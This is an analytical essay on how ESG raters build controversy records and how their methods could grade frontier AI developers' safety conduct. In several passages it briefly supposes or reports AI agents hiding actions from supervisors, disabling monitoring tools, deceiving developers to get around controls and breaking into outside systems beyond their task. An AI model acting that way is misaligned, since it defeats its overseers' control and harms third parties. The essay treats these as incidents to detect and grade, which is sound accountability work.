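# Controversy screening in ESG ratings and its use for grading AI developers' conduct

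## How ESG raters separate a company's policies from its record

An ESG rating is a research firm's grade of how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. These cover pollution and energy use, the treatment of workers, customers and neighbors, and how the board and managers run the business. Research firms sell the ratings mainly to institutional investors. Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Research FAQ For Companies* (2025) lists asset owners, such as pension funds, and the asset managers who invest for them as buyers of the firm's research on corporate controversies. These investors use the research to exclude certain companies from a portfolio, choose which managements to press for change, and decide how to vote at shareholder meetings. Some providers also build share indexes on their ratings, so a grade can affect which companies an index fund holds.

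Much of the material for a rating comes from the company itself. The Good Lobby, a Brussels advocacy group that studies corporate lobbying, describes one widely used grade in its review *MSCI ESG Ratings*. MSCI, an American index and data company, assigns each company to one of 163 sub-industries. For each sub-industry, it selects two to seven environmental and social issues from a list of 27, based on the harm that this kind of business tends to cause others. Analysts then assess how exposed the company is to those issues and how well it manages them compared with its peers. Governance has a separate score that starts at 10 and falls with each shortcoming. The final grade is a letter rating from AAA to CCC.

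A company can do well under such a method and still behave badly. According to The Good Lobby, MSCI scores oversight of business ethics on what a company discloses about its management practice, such as whether a board committee or a risk officer is responsible for ethics and corruption. A company can earn credit by setting up the committee and describing it in its annual report, but the report is unlikely to show whether the committee has ever stopped a bribe. Comparison with peers also helps some poor performers, since the best company in a bad industry can rate near the top. The rating is also meant to measure resilience to financially material ESG risks, and a company can be resilient to those risks while its conduct harms other people.

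Many raters keep an *incident record* for each company in addition to a *policy score*. The policy score is the part of a rating based on a company's disclosed policies, systems and figures, and the company supplies most of the evidence for it. The incident record is the part based on reported events such as spills, accidents, fines, lawsuits and leaks of customer data, and most of its evidence comes from journalists, regulators, courts and campaign groups. Some providers publish the incident record as a separate product, and some also use it to lower the main score.

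### What a controversy case is

ESG raters usually record incidents as controversy cases. Under MSCI's (2026) definition, a case arises when public reports allege that a company caused or contributed to environmental or social harm, or that its operations, suppliers, products or services are otherwise linked to the harm. Alleged misconduct that makes such harm possible also counts. A case may cover a single event or several related ones, such as a series of discrimination lawsuits. One event may also lead to several cases. After an oil spill, for example, MSCI may open one case for the damage to the local ecosystem and another for the harm to residents.

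MSCI defines an allegation as any publicly reported claim, accusation or criticism, whether or not a court or regulator has taken it up. It accepts allegations only from sources that it or a contractor has vetted, but it does not fact-check them or judge their merit. A controversy case is therefore not a finding that the company did anything wrong. Including unproven allegations helps investors because courts and regulators can take years to reach a finding, and an investor who waited for one would learn of much misconduct too late to act on it. However, a false accusation in a reputable newspaper can enter the record on the same terms as a true one.

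Other raters check more. ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research* describes how analysts investigate only allegations they consider credible, talking to the company and to the people affected to establish the facts. They aim to dismiss allegations that are unfounded or that the company has adequately addressed, and they send the company a draft before publishing an unfavorable assessment. But ISS STOXX does no research unless someone has made an allegation, so an empty file can mean either that a company behaved well or that nobody reported its misconduct.

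### What the main providers claim to measure

MSCI's ESG rating concerns financially relevant risk, whereas its controversies research, according to MSCI, identifies companies whose alleged conduct may damage their reputation. The research is also meant to capture how that conduct affects the world. It does not aim directly at financial materiality, meaning how much an event affects the company's own finances, although MSCI assesses some governance cases by their financial consequences for the company.

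Morningstar Sustainalytics, the research arm of the investment data firm Morningstar, groups related incidents into an "event" and grades the event twice, once for its impact on society and the environment and once for the financial risk it poses to the company. Grades run from category 1 to category 5, the worst, and the event receives the higher of the two. For example, an event with a high impact on the public (category 4) that is financially immaterial to the company (category 2) is rated category 4. Sustainalytics sells this research separately and also uses some of the events in its main product, the ESG Risk Rating.

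RepRisk, a Swiss data firm, goes furthest in separating a company's record from its policies, because it excludes what companies disclose about themselves. RepRisk's *Transparency Commitment Charter* says the aim is to identify material risks from business conduct and risks to reputation, and claims that a company "cannot influence its score" because all the research comes from outside the company. The firm does not regard its dataset as an ESG rating, according to The Good Lobby's *RepRisk Rating*. It produces an index of reputational exposure from 0 to 100, and a letter grade from AAA to D that combines the index with the risks of the countries and sectors where a company operates.

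RepRisk covers more than 266,000 companies, including private ones. This matters for AI developers, some of which grew very large before they sold shares to the public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not list its shares until November 2026, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter.

ISS, a proxy-voting adviser owned by ISS STOXX, measures conduct against international standards, including the UN Global Compact and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It rates severity by the actual or potential impact on society or the environment. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) acquired its ESG scores with the data company Refinitiv. They measure a company's performance relative to its peers, mainly from data that the company reports, and a separate controversies score draws on the news. S&P Global bases its score largely on a long annual questionnaire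 to companies, supplements it with public documents, and monitors media reports for incidents. It says the score measures how well a company manages material ESG risks, opportunities and impacts.

Raters disagree about the same company partly because their aims differ. An investor who wants to know whether a scandal will cost money needs a rating of financial risk. That rating can mislead people who want to know how a company treats others, so they need a rating of harm instead. Sustainalytics considers a company's financial health when it assesses financial risk, so the same harm could look less serious at a richer firm. A grave impact still shows in the final grade, because Sustainalytics uses the higher of its harm and financial risk grades. A purely financial measure would lack this protection, so it would be a poor way to grade a well-funded AI developer.

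### Safety frameworks and the ratings of AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, present the same problem. Their main policy document is the safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where developers promised to do so. According to the paper, the core of a good framework is a set of if-then rules: if tests show that a model has passed a certain level of risk, matching safeguards must be in place, and if the developer cannot provide them, it should pause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists other contents that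 these policies share, including when tests take place, who oversees the policy and how the company may change it.

A framework is evidence of what a company intends to do, but the company can act differently. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of a company not following through on a commitment. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality. But it also found that Meta had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*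 (2025) had already described a persistent gap between published governance frameworks and safety practices across the industry.

The gap between policy and record is harder to measure for AI developers' frameworks than in ordinary ESG work, partly because many of the commitments are vague. When a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", outsiders have trouble telling whether it kept its word. California's SB 53 may encourage this vagueness. It requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, which gives them a reason to promise little.

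Companies can also rewrite their policies. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative. A rater who compares conduct only with the current policy will miss a promise that the company withdrew before it had to keep it.

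Several outside groups grade AI developers, and they differ in how much they rely on evidence of policy or of conduct. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, grades only the text of the frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies risks, sets limits on them, reduces them and assigns responsibility. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%. Firm wording earns higher marks than discretionary wording, which makes the scores more useful for checking conduct later. But the scores don't measure conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate developers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through.

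Those figures also warrant caution because Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026.

The AI Safety Index is broader. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades, which the Future of Life Institute averaged. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. This edition was the first to include an incident record, "Major Safety Incidents & Response",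 but it is only one of nine indicators in the current harms domain. Evidence collection ended on June 3, 2026.

The index does cover conduct, and one of its findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior", but it depends heavily on disclosure. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also sent every company a survey, and the five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may lead to a better grade, partly because the survey response is itself an indicator. The published results do not separate these explanations, and the institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral, which came last and did not respond, told the news agency AFP that the index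 does not suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify.

Other efforts are narrower or older. AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what developers do to prevent catastrophic risks. He last updated it and its companion project, AISafetyClaims.org, in September 2025. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, begun in 2023, grades how open developers are about their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. This study comes closer to grading conduct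 than SaferAI does, but it counts only behavior that companies have disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it.

AI developers can rank differently depending on which evidence a rater uses. SaferAI's study puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

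Raters have some reason to rely on policies when grading AI developers. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn that way. A company's past incidents cannot show how it would handle a danger that has not yet arisen, but they can show whether it kept its promises when smaller things went wrong. AI ratings have developed this part of the evidence least.

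### The steps from a news report to a grade

To add such a record, a rater must first find the incidents and decide which company each one belongs to. This is not always obvious when one firm trains a model, a second builds a product on it and a customer misuses the product. The rater must then grade how serious each incident was, including near misses that did little harm but could have done a great deal, and choose whether incidents lower the policy score in proportion or whether one grave incident can cap it. Raters also need a rule for when old incidents count less or stop counting. They need to correct for press coverage too, because a company that reporters watch closely will accumulate more cases than an obscure one that behaves no better. Finally, they have to test whether the resulting score tracks what companies actually do.

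## Finding incidents and tying them to a company

Every incident record starts with text from an outside source. RepRisk (2026) screens 2.5 million documents a day from more than 150,000 public sources in 80 languages, including global newspapers, regulators, local media, blogs and social media. MSCI monitors more than 3,400 news outlets, government bodies and non-governmental organizations (NGOs).

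The number of languages a rater reads matters less for AI developers than for mining companies. In 2025 RepRisk worked in 23 languages, which it calculated were official languages in countries producing more than 95% of the world's GDP. The languages it added later probably help most with plantations and factories in smaller economies. Frontier AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, and the journalists who follow them write in languages that large raters already read. A rater of AI developers is more likely to miss an incident because nobody outside the company heard about it than because it was reported in a language the rater doesn't read.

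### From documents to a case

RepRisk first uses software to remove duplicates and group articles about the same story across languages, which cuts each day's 2.5 million documents to about 150,000. Machine-learning models then score each document for relevance and tone, identify the companies it names and match it to an issue such as child labor or corruption. The models discard documents they classify as irrelevant and queue the rest for review by more than 150 analysts. If the analysts had to read all 150,000, each would have about 1,000 a day, so software makes most of the decisions to reject documents.

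An analyst confirms or corrects the software's tags, grades the incident and writes a short summary with help from a text-generating model. A senior analyst checks the work before publication. The models learn from the analysts' corrections, which should make them more accurate on the kinds of story analysts see. The corrections help less with stories the models wrongly discard, unless someone regularly checks a sample of the discarded stories. The models are most likely to make this mistake with new kinds of incident. For example, a filter trained on two decades of spills, strikes and bribery cases may not recognize a report that an AI agent hid its actions from its supervisors.

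ISS STOXX's process is similar. AI and manually set rules filter media stories before its news analysts see them, but the analysts read publications from NGOs, trade unions and government agencies directly. A rater of AI developers could do the same with the few dozen organizations that regularly publish on AI failures, which are too few to need a filter.

Raters also differ in whether they start from a list of companies. RepRisk searches for 28 issues and records any company that turns up, whether or not its shares are publicly traded. About 100 companies a day enter its dataset with a first incident, and the total had reached 354,897 by September 2026, according to RepRisk. Some 93% of companies in the dataset have no listed shares. ISS STOXX's norm-based research covers more than 26,000 issuers, including the members of the major stock indexes, so a privately held AI developer may not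 be included.

The next task is to avoid counting one event many times. RepRisk records an incident once, from the most influential source that reported it, and adds it again only if the story develops, a more influential source takes it up, or the same issue reappears for the same company in the same country after six weeks. RepRisk treats a reappearance after six weeks as a possible sign that the company has not resolved the problem, but it could also mean that the press is still interested. A lawsuit against a famous AI company could in principle re-enter the record eight times in a year without any new misconduct.

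Under Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Methodology* (2024), by contrast, the first report of a company's harmful activity opens an incident, and analysts attach later developments to it in an "incident chain". Some updates change the incident's scores, and others only add context. This handles the lawsuit better because it keeps the complaint, the hearing and the settlement in one chain.

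AI products make it harder to say what counts as the same incident. Suppose a flaw in one model lets users extract instructions for making a weapon, and five newspapers each report on a different user who did so. An analyst could treat the flaw as the misconduct and open one chain with four updates, or treat each misuse separately and open five chains. The first approach seems better for grading a developer, since the company made one mistake and can fix it once. The number of users who exploited the flaw should then count towards the incident's severity.

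### Which sources count

In Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Research* (2025), the firm sorts the sources that it considers reputable into six types:

- leading media outlets with global reach or wide national circulation
- company reports, regulators, courts and intergovernmental organizations
- leading NGOs, academic bodies and research institutes
- smaller news outlets with regional or local reach
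- trade publications, labor unions and industry coalitions
- small NGOs and think tanks

Sustainalytics judges a source on factual accuracy, objectivity, timeliness, use of evidence and political bias. An assessment needs at least two reliable sources, at least one of them from the past three years. For a downgrade to Category 4 or 5, the two worst grades, two reputable sources from the past three years must corroborate the information, and the evidence must include at least one international or reliable national news outlet, leading international NGO, regulatory filing, court document or company report. A quality control committee then reviews the decision.

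These rules guard against rumor, but they would delay the use of some of the best evidence about AI, because security researchers, specialist newsletters and small non-profits that test models often find problems first. Two such sources could support a mild grade if Sustainalytics accepted them as reputable, but Category 4 would require a major newspaper to report the event or the developer to confirm it in its own reporting.

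Counting sources also helps little when they all depend on the same one. Two newspapers that repeat a single leaked memo don't corroborate each other. ISS STOXX has a stricter test. It calls an allegation "verified" only if an authoritative body confirms that the company is responsible, and that body must have first-hand knowledge or rely on other authoritative sources. Repeating a third party's accusation is not enough. The company itself can serve as the authoritative body, so a developer's honest public account of its own incident verifies the allegation.

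RepRisk needs only one source. It grades sources by reach, from local media and social media up to a few global outlets. In answers to a US senator, RepRisk (2022) described reach as a proxy for credibility. It also confirmed that its sources included the state-controlled outlets Russia Today and Xinhua, and left clients to decide how to use the results. The firm screens out trolling sources but does not verify allegations. RepRisk sets out to assess how much an accusation could damage a company's reputation, and reach is a fair measure of that. But it is a poor guide to whether the accusation is true, especially in a technical field, where a researcher with few readers may know more than a reporter at a global newspaper.

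### Assigning the case to a company

Analysts must then decide whose record the incident belongs on. When the company involved has an owner, raters apply ownership rules, which differ enough between raters to change the result.

ISS STOXX attributes a company's cases to any other company that owns at least half of it or controls appointments to its board. It also attributes them to any company that owns at least half of that parent. It does not attribute cases to subsidiaries or sister companies, except for financing vehicles, which share their parent's assessment. It attributes a joint venture's cases to every partner, whatever the size of their stake.

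MSCI is more lenient toward joint venture partners. It treats a partner as directly involved only if the partner owns at least 30% of the venture or is its main operator. It usually classifies any other partner's role as Indirect.

Morningstar Sustainalytics defines a controlling interest as more than 50% of voting shares. It typically calls a stake of 10–50% a minority interest and one below 20% insignificant, which leaves analysts some discretion between 10% and 20%. An owner may be held less accountable for what happens at the owned company, depending on how much control it has and the owned company's relative size. A case can also move from the owner to the owned company if the owned company took part in the misconduct, benefited from it or made it possible.

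Alphabet wholly owns Google DeepMind, so each of these rules puts DeepMind's incidents on Alphabet's record, beside antitrust cases and labor disputes unrelated to AI safety. A rater grading the AI developer has to separate DeepMind's incidents from the rest. Microsoft, by contrast, held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, which is below both the 30% and the 50% thresholds. An OpenAI incident would therefore affect Microsoft's record weakly or not at all, unless Microsoft's own products were involved.

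In the most common case in AI, a developer sells access to its model to another company that puts it in a product, and ownership does not settle whether the developer is tied to an incident. ISS STOXX regards a company as contributing to the harm if it supplies a product or service, whether general or custom-made, to the business at the center of a controversy. This rule could cover a developer whose model powers a bank's faulty chatbot. MSCI would usually give the developer an Indirect role if a third party had misused the model.

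Both rules depend on knowing who the developer was, and news stories often name only the deployer, the company that put the system to use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares, but the airline had given the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. An analyst reading such a ruling can open a case for the deployer but not for the developer. Analysts would have to ask the deployer which model it used, and raters that rely only on published allegations are not set up to do that.

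### What a rater admits as an incident

MSCI opens a case only when someone alleges harm or misconduct, not when a company lacks a policy, public commitment or system of checks. A company with no human rights policy therefore keeps a clean incident record if there are no allegations against it. This is useful because it avoids penalizing a missing policy twice, once in the policy score and again in the incident record.

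The harm need not have happened yet. MSCI accepts allegations about planned actions, such as protests over an unbuilt oil pipeline, although it generally assigns these allegations its lowest level of harm. AI critics can use this rule, since many of their concerns are about harm that a model might cause later.

Morningstar Sustainalytics defines an incident as a company activity that adversely affects stakeholders or the environment, and the activity must fit one of 58 incident types. The number of types has changed; it was 46 in December 2024. Analysts give each incident a main type, which determines the broader event it belongs to. They can add other tags, but only the supply chain tag changes which event that is. For example, child labor at a supplier belongs to a different event from child labor in the company's own factory.

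Morningstar Sustainalytics excludes incidents that it thinks cannot yield objective data. Its main example is disputes over contiguous territory, where the rival parties share a land or river border. Its list of such disputes includes Kashmir and Western Sahara. Human rights cases unconnected to these disputes remain eligible. Sustainalytics argues that governments and advocacy groups disagree about which norms apply in such places, that media reports are partisan, and that companies can become associated with a dispute they have no part in. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but the exclusion leaves investors without a record of conduct that many of them care about. A similar rule could exclude broad accusations against AI developers, such as the claim that a company is fueling a dangerous race, because they contain no date, victim or quantity to record.

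Three hypothetical events show how these rules would treat AI developers.

In the first case, a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, the user is hospitalized, and the family's lawsuit makes the national news. Most raters would readily accept this as a controversy. MSCI has a theme for product safety and quality, Sustainalytics has incident types for harmful products and services, and RepRisk has an issue for the health effects of products. ISS STOXX covers human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, so it would probably have to treat the case as a human rights matter.

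The second event is an intrusion in which an AI agent, given a task by its developer, breaks into another company's computer system, looks around and leaves without damaging anything or taking data. MSCI's privacy and data security theme covers breaches that affect a company's customers or clients, and the owner of this system is neither. An analyst would have to use a broader theme, perhaps the catch-all category for effects on people other than customers and workers. The lack of damage would not exclude the case, because MSCI recognizes "procedural failings with little or no actual damage". The data privacy type described by Morningstar Sustainalytics concerns customer or employee data and companies whose defenses were inadequate, so it fits cases where the rated company was the one attacked. Under Sustainalytics' approach, the intrusion might not count as an incident, since nobody suffered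 an obvious adverse effect.

RepRisk could classify the intrusion as a violation of national legislation, because many countries make unauthorized access a crime. At least one rater would therefore probably record it, but under a category that gives little indication of why it matters. An investor searching for AI agents that acted outside their permitted limits would not find it. Grading such near misses is a separate problem, because a method based on damage done will give them a low score.

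In the third event, a developer releases a model without the safety report it had promised for every new model. MSCI would not open a case over the missing report alone. It could open one if newspapers or lawmakers accused the company of misconduct, since its governance theme includes allegations of inadequate oversight. Morningstar Sustainalytics lists "insufficient disclosure" as a kind of governance incident, so it could more easily count the event as an incident.

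If the law required the missing report, critics can allege a legal violation as well as a broken promise, and raters already accept allegations of legal violations. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. For promises that no law backs, an AI rater would need a separate incident type, such as "alleged breach of a published safety commitment". The text of the commitment, its due date and the absence of the promised document would be fairly objective evidence.

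### Notice, reply and appeal

Raters disagree about whether to ask a company about an accusation against it, even though the company may be the first to know that the accusation is wrong. RepRisk (2022) has no process for engaging with companies, does not revise its analysis when they send information, and does not let them attach a comment, though they can contact the firm with questions. This policy keeps companies from lobbying for a better score, but it also prevents them from using their own documents to correct a false report.

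Morningstar Sustainalytics emails a company when it is considering a Category 4 or 5 assessment. Companies can also comment on any event through an online portal. The firm asks them to focus on factual errors and to report disputes that they have settled or resolved. It accepts only public documents as support, so anyone can check the evidence that led it to change a grade.

ISS STOXX contacts the company when it begins researching an allegation, and always does so for cases that receive an amber or red signal. It shows its draft report to the company but not to the people who made the allegation. It also accepts some non-public information, including factual clarifications and outside reviews of the company's processes, if the information is unlikely to move the price of a security. S&P Global also asks companies for information about controversies, a step listed in the contents of its *MSA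 Methodology Guidebook*.

The choice between public and private evidence matters for AI incidents because the best record of what an agent did is usually a log on the developer's servers. A rater that accepts only public documents gives the developer a reason to publish the log, but the developer may have good grounds to withhold parts of it, such as details that would help someone repeat an attack. A rater that accepts the log in private might reach a more accurate judgment, but readers could not check it. Letting an independent evaluator inspect the log and publish a summary would reduce both problems.

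Under the reply procedures at Sustainalytics and ISS STOXX, the rater makes the final decision, but European law now adds some outside supervision. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 on ESG ratings entered into force on January 2, 2025, and has applied since July 2, 2026. Providers that operate in the EU must get authorization from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) or qualify through one of the routes for foreign firms. Larger providers that were already active have until November 2, 2026, to apply.

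The regulation requires providers to publish information about their methods, manage conflicts of interest and keep records. A provider must notify a rated company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating, so that the company can point out factual errors. It must also have a procedure for investigating complaints, including those about the data behind a rating. A company cannot appeal to ESMA on the merits of a rating, because ESMA may not interfere with the content of ratings or with the methods. The notice requirement applies to the first issue of a rating, and appears to leave later downgrades to the provider's own procedures. Most new incidents take effect through such downgrades.

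Under the regulation, an ESG rating is an opinion or score based on an established method and a defined ranking system, whatever the provider calls it. Raw ESG data are not covered. The regulation might therefore not apply to a list of incidents, but it probably would apply to a controversy grade from 1 to 5. If it applies to RepRisk's letter grade, RepRisk would have to change its practice of not engaging with companies.

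### Public sources of AI incidents

A rater of AI developers does not need to build its own screening system. Since 2018, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, a public ranking of companies, has used RepRisk's data in assessing serious allegations, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Human rights risks and the need for an outside-in perspective*. Several free AI incident databases also cover events that an ESG rater's categories might miss.

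The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public. Its editors decide whether a report describes an AI system involved in harm or near harm, and they group reports about the same event under one incident number. Each entry has separate fields for the alleged deployer, the alleged developer and the people harmed. This is the most useful structure for grading developers, but the developer field is only as accurate and complete as the news story behind it. Entries about fake videos, for instance, often list an unknown developer because the reporter could not tell which tool was used. The database also depends on somebody noticing a story and submitting it.

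The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software rather than volunteers and scans news from around the world. It separates incidents, where an AI system led to harm, from hazards, where harm was plausible but did not occur. The hazard category would suit the hypothetical intrusion better than anything the ESG raters offer. Automation gives the monitor wide coverage but also more classification errors. The monitor sorts events mainly by features such as industry, type of harm and affected group, so a user who wants all the incidents involving one developer has to search the articles for the company's name.

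AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent volunteer project, has a broader scope. It records disputes about secrecy, ethics and misleading claims as well as harmful events, so it could include the hypothetical missing safety report. It lists developers and deployers separately. Its totals are hard to compare with those of other databases because a criticized product and a fatal accident each count as one entry.

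MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. This saves raters work, but they cannot count the tracker as a second source for an event, because it adds no reporting of its own.

All four rely mainly on what journalists and other outsiders publish, so they usually miss events inside a developer's own systems. *Detection probability*, the chance that an incident reaches the rater's sources, is fairly high when a chatbot injures a customer and probably very low when an agent disables a monitoring tool during training.

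Developers' own publications fill part of this gap. A system card, a document that accompanies a new model, describes the tests the developer ran and often reports misbehavior the developer observed. Some developers also publish reports on incidents and misuse by users. These documents always identify the developer and can contain detail that no reporter could get, but they omit whatever the developer did not look for or chose to leave out. ESG raters would also treat them differently. Sustainalytics accepts company reports as a source and ISS STOXX accepts a company's admission as verification, whereas RepRisk would wait for someone else to report on them. A rater that reads system cards closely should also avoid penalizing companies for being candid.

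Independent evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test models directly and name the developer when they publish. They can correct a developer's account, although they often depend on the same developer for access. Most of their findings come from staged tests. A model that breaks into a simulated bank demonstrates a capability, but it has not harmed anyone or entered a system without permission. A rater should keep such results out of the incident record and use them to judge how seriously to take a similar event outside the laboratory.

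### Legal duties to report

Governments have begun to require developers to report incidents that outsiders might not see. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how those providers can comply. Meta declined to sign the code, but it must still comply with the act.

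| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", including injury or death from loss of control over a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents involving frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
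| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incidents", including death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

These duties identify the developer more reliably than news stories do, because the developer files the report. But the thresholds are high. The hypothetical patient's hospital stay would not normally qualify in California, where the law focuses on loss of control of a model, theft of model weights, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It could qualify in the EU as serious harm to health. The harmless intrusion would count in California only if the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test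 designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU code it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

Raters also cannot read the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. EU authorities must also protect confidential information. Secrecy probably encourages fuller reporting, but it leaves raters with a count of incidents that they cannot tie to companies. A rater could ask each developer to disclose how many reports it has filed, and reflect a refusal in the policy score. An incident would enter the record only if the developer, a regulator or a journalist made it public.

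## Grading how serious an incident is

Of the large raters, MSCI publishes the most mechanical procedure for grading a case, which makes it the easiest to try out on AI incidents. An analyst judges how severe the case is, what role the company played and whether the matter is still open. A table converts these judgments into a score from 0 (worst) to 9. A company with no cases scores 10.

### MSCI's procedure

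The analyst starts with the nature of the alleged harm, which MSCI ranks by how hard it would be to repair. Deaths, torture, enslavement and the destruction of ecosystems are Very Serious. Long-lasting damage, such as a debilitating injury, is Serious, and damage that treatment or repair can undo is Medium. The Minimal grade generally covers harm that critics predict or that nobody has yet defined, along with procedural failings that do little or no damage.

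Next comes the scale of the impact. In most social cases this is a head count: fewer than 10 people is Low, 10 to 24 is Limited, 25 to 999 is Extensive, and 1,000 or more is Extremely Widespread. When the reports give no number, the analyst chooses Low if the effect seems local and Limited if it seems far-reaching. The two grades together give a first estimate of severity:

| Nature of harm | Low scale | Limited scale | Extensive scale | Extremely Widespread scale |
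|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Moderate |
| Medium | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
| Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| Very Serious | Moderate | Severe | Very Severe | Very Severe |

Special circumstances can then move the severity by one level. It goes up if the case allegedly harmed certain vulnerable groups or a natural site on UNESCO's World Heritage List, or if the company allegedly tried to obstruct an investigation, cover up the event or punish workers who spoke out. It goes down for "legacy" cases, where at least 20 years have passed since a high-impact event or since the company stopped or remedied a harmful practice, so no frontier AI developer will benefit from this rule for a long time.

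The company's role is Direct if its own operations, products or staff allegedly caused or contributed to the harm. It is Indirect if the connection runs through a business partner, or if someone else misused the product. Status depends mainly on what the company has done about the problem and whether anyone is still criticizing it. The final score comes from this table:

| Role and status | Minor case | Moderate case | Severe case | Very Severe case |
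|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Ongoing | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct, Partially Concluded | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Direct, Concluded | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Indirect, Ongoing | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect, Partially Concluded | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Indirect, Concluded | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A score of 0 brings a red flag, 1 an orange flag, 2 to 4 a yellow flag, and anything higher a green one.

Suppose an explosion at a company's chemical plant kills six workers. Deaths count as Very Serious harm, and six deaths count as Low in scale, so the case is Moderate. The company's role is Direct because it ran the plant, and the case is Ongoing because it has not yet compensated the families. The resulting score is 4, a yellow flag. If managers had fired workers for complaining about safety, the case would rise to Severe and score 1, an orange flag. Ten deaths would also make it Severe, and 25 would make it Very Severe,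 with a score of 0 and a red flag.

MSCI has to rank thousands of companies and reserves the red flag for very few of them, even though many people would find a yellow flag lenient for six deaths. According to Aviva Investors (2021), a British asset manager, only 28 of the 6,969 companies in MSCI's dataset scored 0 at the time. MSCI has since revised the method.

For direct, ongoing cases, moving from Moderate to Severe lowers the score by three points, while moving from Severe to Very Severe lowers it by one. An analyst's choice between Moderate and Severe therefore affects the score most, and that choice can depend on whether nine or ten people died.

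### Leaked data and harmful products

MSCI sets higher thresholds for privacy cases. A breach is Extremely Widespread if it affects at least 1 million people or occurs in five or more countries, and Low if it affects fewer than 3,000 people. The nature of the harm depends largely on what happened to the data. The harm is Very Serious if someone used the data for extortion or terrorism, and Serious if they used it for identity theft. Unauthorized access to medical or financial data is Medium even without evidence of misuse. A general breach in which hackers could have done harm but did none is Minimal.

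Suppose a chatbot company leaks the conversations of 2 million users, and no misuse comes to light. The harm is Minimal and the scale Extremely Widespread, so the case is Moderate and scores 4 if it is direct and ongoing. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so an analyst might treat the conversations as medical or financial data. The harm would then be Medium and the case Severe, and the score would fall to 1, changing the flag from yellow to orange. An investigation by even a small data protection office could have the same effect, because MSCI lists regulatory investigations under Medium harm regardless of the size of the regulator.

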